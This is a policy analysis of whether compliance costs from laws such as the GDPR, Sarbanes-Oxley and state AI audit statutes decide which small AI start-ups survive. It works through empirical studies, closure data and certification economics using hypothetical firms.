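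Later estimates differ, so the direction of the result is better established than its size. An analysis by Jia and Wagman, carried by PR Newswire, found 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, also compared EU start-ups with those in the rest of the world and found the largest effects among newer companies, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers.

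The timing supports a link to the GDPR, because the effect was considerably smaller between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018, when it began to apply. But a comparison between regions can exaggerate the loss. If investors moved ten deals from Berlin to Boston, the EU would have ten fewer and the US ten more, so the gap would grow by 20 although the EU had lost only ten.

The study also covers a short period. According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the drop occurred within a year of the law taking effect. Investors did not yet know how strictly regulators would enforce the GDPR, and some may have waited to find out. If so, investment could have recovered later.

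This is probably the GDPR finding most relevant to AI start-ups, many of which are young and depend on data and venture funding. If uncertainty put investors off, a clear qualifying standard might reassure them, much as admission to the UK's financial sandbox seems to have done. If investors instead expected the GDPR to make data businesses permanently less profitable, a safe harbour would help only by lowering the cost of complying. Jia and colleagues measured deals, so their results do not show how many companies closed for lack of money.

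### Did the GDPR remove a third of Android apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the total number of apps had fallen by about a third. The paper estimates that the number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the law took effect.

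The apps that disappeared had few users, and their share of total usage averaged only 3.3%. The drop in new apps may have mattered more, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that the GDPR did not discourage only weak ideas. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

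Critics of the GDPR now often cite the study. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives it as an example of industry-supported research, but the study's acknowledged funder is the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The GDPR applies to any app with European users, so the researchers could not find similar apps that were unaffected by it. Of the apps from EU developers, 42.1% disappeared in the year after the law took effect. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the average ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The EU figure falls within that range, so either the GDPR drove out apps worldwide or something else was removing them.

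Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google was removing apps from the Play Store around the time the GDPR took effect. They describe a clean-up aimed at outdated apps, copies of popular apps, and apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. On one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, the number of apps fell by 116,654. Developers are unlikely to have withdrawn that many apps on the same day, so a bulk removal by Google is a better explanation.

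Apple's store had no similar collapse. It lost about 8% of its apps before the GDPR and about 10% over the following quarters, continuing a decline that began in 2016. Apple had long charged developers a yearly fee and reviewed apps by hand, so it had fewer abandoned apps to clear out.

Part of this explanation is doubtful. Kollnig and Binns emphasise technical requirements that Google announced in December 2017, but these applied to new apps and updates, starting in the second half of 2018. Google said they would not affect existing apps that nobody was updating. The requirements therefore cannot explain why so many old apps disappeared in spring 2018, although Google's other checks might.

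Google clearing out apps from its store could also explain several patterns that Janßen and colleagues attribute to the GDPR. Within a quarter, 29.7% of apps that asked for access to sensitive information disappeared, compared with 15.6% of other apps. But Google was checking whether such apps had privacy policies. The apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates, as one would expect if they had been abandoned.

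The drop in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Google's clean-up can't explain why it also happened on Apple's store. Each store received about 200,000 new apps a quarter in mid-2017, and by late 2018 the number had halved on both. However, the number began to fall before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and in 2017 Apple had tightened its rules against apps built from templates. Some developers may have held back because they knew the GDPR was coming, while others may have found it harder to publish a low-quality app.

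The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. The regulation therefore probably reduced the number of apps, but nobody has shown that it removed a third of them.

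Even a reliable count of lost apps would not show how many small firms closed, because a developer with ten apps could drop nine and stay in business.

For AI developers, the survey is more useful than the store data. Of the developers surveyed, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge, and 36% said they did not know enough about the regulation's details. A clear qualifying standard could help the second group. But 38% of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. Fennick would not have this problem because clinics pay for its tool.

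The point about unpredictable success probably does apply to AI. Coding tools have made software much cheaper to write, so a fixed legal cost is now a larger share of the cost of trying an idea. If each idea costs $5,000 in development and $20,000 in legal work, a team with $100,000 can try four ideas, compared with 20 if it had no legal work to pay for.

### Why websites kept Google and dropped smaller suppliers

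Regulation can also hurt small firms through their customers. Website owners typically rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. Many of these vendors collect personal data, so after the GDPR took effect, website owners had to consider whether their vendors could make them liable.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned each site up to 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4.

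The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each vendor's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A higher number means that a few vendors have more of the market. Suppose 100 websites all use vendors A and B. Each vendor has half of the market, so the index is

50² + 50² = 5,000.

If 50 of the sites then drop B, A has two-thirds of the market and B has one-third:

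66.7² + 33.3² ≈ 5,560.

Concentration has risen even though A has gained no customers and B is still in business.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after one week | Concentration after one week | Concentration at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −15% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Counting visitors | −10.9% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
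| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google gained the most from these choices. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by about 6%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favour large vendors because they have better products or seem legally safer.

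Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. Websites may have found ways to comply while using more vendors, or they may have stopped worrying. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The long-run figures are also less reliable, because websites had been adding vendors for years before the GDPR and would probably have kept adding them without it.

Evidence from apps also suggests little lasting change. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, looked for tracking software in nearly two million Android apps, about half from 2017 and the rest from 2020. The median app referred to five tracking companies in both years. On the scale used above, concentration rose from 1,120 to 1,150, but fell from 710 to 670 when popular apps were given more weight. The number of independent tracking companies present in at least one app in a thousand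 fell from 102 to 89, partly because of takeovers. The study cannot show whether the GDPR caused any of these changes.

A hospital choosing an AI supplier may behave as the websites did. If it cannot tell whether Fennick's tool complies with the law, it may buy from a large company it trusts to have good lawyers. A certificate could reduce the large company's advantage by giving the hospital a reason to trust Fennick too. But if large companies hold the same certificate, Fennick will still have to compete with them on everything else.

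The change might also happen more slowly in AI. A website can remove a vendor in minutes, while a hospital would have to retrain its staff and move its records. Fennick would be less likely to lose its existing customers in a week, but would find it harder to win back any that left.

### The cost of a compulsory audit

American securities law shows what a compulsory outside audit can cost. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its financial controls every year, and an outside auditor to check them. Some companies with a public float below $75 million could wait until 2007 to comply, so economists could compare companies above and below that threshold.

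Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below the float limit for complying with section 404. Because some companies had deliberately stayed below the limit, Iliev also used each company's float in 2002, before companies had a reason to keep it low. He found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the limit. Companies that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but the law reduced the market value of small firms overall.

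This is stronger evidence than most of the GDPR studies, because companies just above and just below the limit were otherwise similar. It shows less about companies far from the limit, and the first years of a new audit are likely to be the most expensive. In 2007 regulators replaced the original auditing standard with one that let auditors do less work at smaller and simpler companies.

In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from an outside audit of their internal financial controls, although their managers must still assess those controls. This tiered duty is similar to letting small AI developers test their own products.

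The result is most relevant to laws that require AI labs to hire auditors, such as the one in Illinois. It suggests that audits will be expensive at first, especially as AI auditors have less experience and fewer agreed methods than accountants do, and that regulators can reduce the cost later by revising the auditing standard. The companies Iliev studied were much larger than Fennick, though. An extra $500,000 a year in audit fees would equal about 0.6% of the float of a company with an $80 million float, but half of Fennick's revenue.

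### More listings, but no cheaper

In 2012 Congress passed the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act to encourage more companies to list their shares. The act created lighter rules for "emerging growth companies", originally those with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue. For up to five years after listing, such a company can disclose less about its finances and executives' pay, and it does not need an outside audit of its financial controls. Before listing, it can submit its documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially and sound out large investors.

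*The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (2015), by Michael Dambra, Laura Field and Matthew Gustafson, estimates that the act led to 21 more listings a year, an increase of 25%, after accounting for market conditions. The increase was largest among companies that stood to lose most from revealing their plans, such as biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. Biotechnology shares were also doing very well at the time, and the effect of this is hard to separate completely from the effect of the law.

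However, Susan Chaplinsky, Kathleen Weiss Hanley and Katie Moon found no reduction in accounting, legal or underwriting fees in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (2017), which examined 312 emerging growth companies that filed to list between 2012 and 2015. The companies also sold their shares more cheaply, relative to the price on the first day of trading, than other newly listed companies did. A company that sells five million shares at $10 misses out on $10 million if they close at $12 on the first day. Investors may have demanded a lower price because they knew less about the companies.

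Both findings can be true, because the act made trying to list less risky without reducing the fees. Suppose a drug company has a 40% chance of having to abandon its listing, and if it does, having published its plans will cost it $5 million by helping its competitors. The expected loss is $2 million. If the company can file confidentially and withdraw before its plans become public, it avoids that loss but still pays its lawyers as much as before.

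More listings also do not mean that more companies were founded, since a company is usually several years old when it lists and could have stayed private or sold itself to a larger one instead. Neither study measured whether the new listings made any industry less concentrated.

An AI law could borrow the confidential filing more easily than the five-year limit. A company's age is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is, so a new developer's medical tool might need as much testing as an older developer's. A legislature could let developers show a regulator their test results in private and learn whether they meet the qualifying standard before they announce a product. A lab like Corrie might value this highly, because its research methods are its main asset. Fennick has fewer secrets to protect and would still have to pay for the tests.

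## Whether compliance decides which small AI teams survive

A safe harbour can save a team only if compliance is what threatens it. Most start-ups fail for other reasons, and records of recent closures give some idea of how many failures regulation could have caused.

### Why start-ups close

CB Insights, which sells data on private companies, studied 431 venture-backed start-ups that had shut down since 2023. It used founder interviews, announcements and public post-mortems to identify why 385 of them closed, and many had more than one reason.

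| Reason | Share of closures |
|---|---|
| Ran out of capital | 70% |
| Too few people wanted the product | 43% |
| Bad timing | 29% |
| Each sale earned too little | 19% |

CB Insights treats running out of money as the final stage of a startup's failure rather than its cause, and regulation is not among the main causes it discusses. But the study covers every industry, and founders choose what to admit in public. A founder who spent $200,000 on lawyers and then could not pay the staff might report only that the company ran out of money.

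SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025) covers AI companies separately. Its data come from SimpleClosure's own customers, who pay it to wind up their companies. Most of the AI companies that closed sold applications that were little more than an interface to somebody else's model. Changes in the model's price squeezed their margins, customers could leave easily, and rivals soon offered the same features. Companies selling infrastructure and developer tools closed less often, but had raised about twice as much and often competed directly with large cloud providers.

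Fennick has some of the same weaknesses. If its model supplier started selling its own message-sorting tool, a certificate alone would not keep the clinics from switching.

The median AI company in that study had raised about $2.4 million. A team spending $100,000 a month would use that up in 24 months. A safe harbour costing $60,000 a year would shorten this to just under 23 months. Losing that month could ruin a team about to sign a large contract, but it would make no difference to a team with no prospective customers. Other bills can be as large. If the team paid $200,000 a year for access to another company's model, a 30% price rise would also cost it $60,000 a year.

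SimpleClosure lists regulation, long research cycles and a need for capital among the burdens on biotech, health-care and climate companies. Health care's share of closures rose from 0.8% to 2.8% in a year. That share is still small, but compliance probably matters more for a team selling to clinics than for one selling writing tools.

### Where the money went

*The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (SimpleClosure, 2026) covers January to June 2026, when AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in US start-ups but made up only 14.4% of the closures SimpleClosure handled. Their share of closures had been 17.7% two years earlier.

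The trend may not be real. Business software companies rose from 7.7% of closures in the 2025 report to 27.3% in the new one, which suggests that SimpleClosure changed how it sorts companies. The new report is also inconsistent about whether the number of AI closures fell. And many of the AI companies are too young to have spent their first investment.

Among companies that gave a reason for closing, 28.1% cited a lack of money and 27.6% cited a founder's decision, conflict or burnout. SimpleClosure argues that AI founders often stop by choice, since 91% of their companies still had cash. But the median balance was $30,000, which a team spending $100,000 a month would use up in nine days, so many of these founders would probably have had to close soon anyway.

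Small teams can disappear from the market without failing, because some accept a better offer from a buyer. The report cites PitchBook figures showing that acquihires, in which the buyer mainly wants the staff, rose from 181 to 322 a year among AI and machine-learning companies.

AI attracts most venture investment, but little of it reaches small teams. Deals of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of US venture investment in the first half of 2026. That left about $52 billion for all smaller deals, less than the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single round. Of the companies that raised at least $1 million in seed funding in 2023, only 24% have raised a later round, compared with at least 55% of earlier groups. The 2023 group has had less time, so the gap will probably narrow.

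Investors are optimistic but have also become more selective, according to S&P Global (2026), which notes that companies with an early lead have often lost it. In *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival*, Blank (2026) argues that AI is making a commodity of the code that older start-ups spent years writing. Founders who began before 2025 may be trying to raise money for a business that no longer makes sense.

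A safe harbour might help a sound company raise money if investors were worried about legal risk, but it cannot fix an obsolete product. A defence against penalties will not persuade an investor who doubts that clinics will buy Fennick's tool.

### What closure data cannot show

Few AI-specific duties applied to small American developers in this period. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, California's SB 53 covers only frontier developers, and Texas places few duties on private companies. Founders were therefore unlikely to blame AI rules for their failures. The figures show that start-ups often fail under light regulation, but not how many more would fail under heavy regulation.

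Europe does not yet provide clear evidence either, because the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Any company that has already left Europe or cancelled a product because of these duties did so in anticipation of them.

Closure records also leave out teams that never started and products that never launched, such as finished apps that some German developers decided not to release after the GDPR.

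### What founders fear

In late 2022, the German organisation appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the draft AI Act. About a third thought their products would count as high-risk, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. But legislators had not finished the act, founders worried about it had more reason to reply, and considering either step is much easier than taking it. Surveying the same companies again after the duties apply, and counting how many have left, would give better evidence.

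American founders raised similar fears at a roundtable that Axios hosted in New York in June 2026. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, sponsored the event. Josh Schwartz, who runs the start-up Phaselaw, said that complying with every applicable privacy law was nearly impossible. John Dearie of the Center for American Entrepreneurship called a patchwork of 50 state standards confusing and dangerous.

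These are opinions voiced at a sponsored event, and Axios reports no one there identifying a company that closed because of such laws. Schwartz's complaint also concerns privacy law, which a safe harbour under an AI statute would probably not affect. The founders had other worries too. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI feared that large companies would get new models before start-ups. Dmitri Mirakyan of Creed saw attempts to use regulation to keep competitors out, but thought the most valuable AI law would help people change careers.

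Regulation can limit a small team's access to models even when the team has broken no rule. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that can process images, released in 2024, gives no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment, although its main dispute there concerned data protection. A Berlin start-up that wanted to license those models could not do so because of Meta's legal concerns, and a safe harbour for the start-up would not have changed that.

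### Demands from buyers and insurers

A company that is exempt from a law can still be held to its requirements by a contract. A hospital that has to check its AI tools will usually ask the supplier for evidence, even if the law doesn't cover the supplier. Governments do the same when they buy software. Fox-Sowell reports that California has tightened its oversight of AI vendors seeking state contracts, requiring them to address bias, civil-rights violations and harmful content.

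Advocates of verification expect demand from buyers to spread it. Lauren Wilson, a senior director at Fathom, testified on Ohio's HB 628 in March 2026. According to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing, she expected early adoption in sales between organisations. She said public school systems and health-care purchasers might prefer vendors that carried an IVO's mark, which she called a "green check". The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists her as a witness in favour of the bill, so this was an advocate's prediction of what buyers would do.

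The forecast is plausible because a school district rarely has anyone who can test an AI tutor, and it could easily ask for a mark from a state-approved body instead. Logan Cullis of the American Consumer Institute warned legislators to stop the voluntary scheme from becoming mandatory in practice, according to Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*.

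Wilson compared the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. American law does not generally require its mark on a toaster, but a manufacturer may struggle to get large shops to stock a toaster without it. If hospitals behaved like those shops, a statutory exemption would help Fennick little.

Insurers could add to the pressure. Some already require security measures for cyber cover, though AI cover is less developed. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A small company whose policy contains one would have to buy separate cover for those claims, and the insurer might ask for test records or a certificate before quoting a price.

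Model suppliers can cut off a customer that breaks their terms of use, which could force an application builder to close within days. A regulator would usually have to give notice before acting, and a court would hear the company's side.

### When a certificate opens doors

Suppose a hospital believes that 20% of tools from unknown start-ups are unreliable, compared with 5% from large companies. A certifier tests them all, passes every reliable tool and catches 80% of the unreliable ones. Of every 100 start-up tools, 80 reliable and 4 unreliable ones pass. The share of unreliable tools among those certified is

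4 ÷ 84 ≈ 4.8%.

A certified start-up now looks about as safe as a large company without a certificate. If the large companies are certified too, their share of unreliable tools falls to about 1%, but their lead over start-ups still shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than four. This helps a team like Fennick, which may have a good product but is unknown to hospitals.

The gain depends on how strict the certifier is. If the test caught only 20% of the 20 unreliable tools, the other 16 would pass along with the 80 reliable ones, and the hospital would still expect about 17% of certified start-up tools to be unreliable. Small teams therefore have more to lose from lenient certification than large companies, which can rely on their reputations.

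A certificate can also shut small teams out. If it costs $60,000 a year and each clinic brings in $6,000 of annual profit before that cost, a company needs ten clinics to pay for it. A new team has to buy the certificate before it has any clinics, while a competitor with 1,000 pays $60 per clinic.

Which effect is larger depends on what buyers would do without the requirement. If hospitals never bought from unknown companies, the requirement gives Fennick a chance it did not have. If they used to try a tool for three months and judge the results, the requirement replaces a free trial with an expensive certificate. A buyer could keep most of the benefit by running a small trial first and asking for the certificate only before a full contract.

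### Do state rules entrench large firms?

Investors and start-up groups argue that compliance decides which small AI teams survive. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, make this argument on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in companies that would have to comply. They point out that a start-up often has no general counsel, cannot easily withdraw its product from one state and cannot pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a large company may employ hundreds of lawyers.

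Their example of New York's RAISE Act is weak. They write that it would make small companies divert money and staff to compliance, but the version they discuss covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation. California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that had not passed, supports their argument better. It would require performance evaluations and outside audits, and they read it as applying even to a developer that never does business in California. They also accept that the need for data, computing power and talent already makes it hard to enter AI development, so on their account state rules add to an existing disadvantage.

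Fathom agrees that a patchwork of laws could put small developers out of business, but it wants voluntary certification that helps the most trustworthy products succeed, with states recognising one another's certificates as they do driving licences. A small team that needed a separate $60,000 audit for each of five states would pay $300,000 a year, while a certificate valid in all five would cost $60,000. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* states that the organisation is funded by philanthropy and takes no money from corporations, including AI labs. It still has an interest in the success of an idea it has promoted for two years.

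States are not yet moving towards a single certificate. TechNet warned that a company working in Ohio, Connecticut and California could face incompatible sets of best practice. The Business Software Alliance raised a similar objection, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both associations have large technology companies as members, so their opposition does not fit the idea that verification is simply a project of the incumbents.

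A shortage of auditors could still make it work like one. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes a letter in which TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups call the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". From 2029, California's AB 1405 will allow only auditors on the state's register to carry out the audits it covers. Registration should keep out incompetent auditors, but it may also keep prices high while few auditors are registered. A large lab can book an auditor a year ahead, while Fennick would have to take whatever time was left.

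The rules also depend on who helps write them. The July draft of SB 813 would have created a standards commission with one seat for a business with fewer than 100 workers. The signed law instead puts the Government Operations Agency in charge. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, working groups will gather views from interested parties. Large companies can pay people to attend those groups, so the agency would have to seek out small developers if it wanted to hear from them.

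### What the labs' support shows

OpenAI endorsed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, the day Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that California could help set the rules for a national system of independent assessment. Anthropic's position is less direct. The Assembly committee listed neither company as a supporter or opponent in July, but it quoted a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models.

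SB 813 is poor evidence that the labs want rules that only they can afford. It is voluntary, so it puts no direct cost on rivals. OpenAI also waited to endorse the bill until the legislature had passed it, so it gave up little by doing so and probably changed little. By then legislators had long since removed the protection that would have been worth most to a rich company.

Lehane gives another motive in his essay when he writes that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Wider adoption would benefit OpenAI even if every small competitor stayed in business. He also writes that frontier rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced labs and not entrench incumbents. A company that wanted to entrench itself might write the same thing, so the scope of the laws OpenAI supports is better evidence of its motives than its statements are.

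Both companies supported Illinois's SB 315, whose audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. Nearly all the direct costs of these laws fall on the labs. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said that SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it separates large companies from small ones, and that Anthropic did not want even to be accused of stifling competition. Support for such laws is weak evidence of whether either lab would oppose an expensive rule for application builders.

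Large companies do not always want more regulation, and they do not always agree on which regulation they want. SB 53 once included a yearly audit, but legislators dropped it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and other large companies disagree over it. Hashim thought Anthropic's own draft federal bill put business interests ahead of safety.

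Incumbents also ask for safe harbours. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI said in the letter that it had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the code (OpenAI, 2025), so it was proposing a standard it already planned to meet. A lab like Corrie, if it sold only to Americans, would have had to sign a European code or negotiate with a federal agency to get the same treatment.

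The labs supply small developers and sometimes compete with them. Fennick pays its supplier for every message it sorts, so the supplier would lose a customer if Fennick closed. If the supplier also sells to clinics itself, it would lose a competitor too. A lab lobbying to make certification compulsory for small application builders, or refusing to supply those without a certificate, would be clearer evidence of a strategy by incumbents.

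### Small teams and large harms

Safety advocates object to relief based on size because harm does not shrink with headcount. Fennick's eight people might serve 100 clinics that each receive 10,000 messages a year. If one message in 200 is urgent and the tool misses 3% of those, then it misses

100 × 10,000 × 1/200 × 3% = 150

urgent messages a year. A company with 5,000 staff that sold an equally accurate tool to ten clinics would miss 15. An exemption based on headcount would free the more dangerous of the two.

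The objection is even stronger for frontier models. Amodei wants outside testers to look for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He would apply the requirement above a threshold of computation, so it would cover Corrie, which has 20 staff. Lehane would exempt start-ups far from the frontier, but he also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If he is right, teams much smaller than Corrie will soon be able to adapt models as capable as those that worry legislators now.

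Large companies usually have more customers, so an exemption for small ones will often cover products that few people use. If Fennick served a single clinic, its tool would miss one or two urgent messages a year, and a $60,000 audit would be hard to justify. Unlike a limit on staff, a limit based on the number of patients or the kind of decision the tool makes would separate these two cases.

Closing a small team can make patients less safe. Suppose nurses working without the tool would miss 5% of urgent messages. If the cost of an audit drove Fennick out of business and its 100 clinics went back to sorting by hand, the clinics would miss 250 urgent messages a year instead of 150. To know whether a rule had made patients safer, a regulator would need the error rate of whatever replaced the tool.
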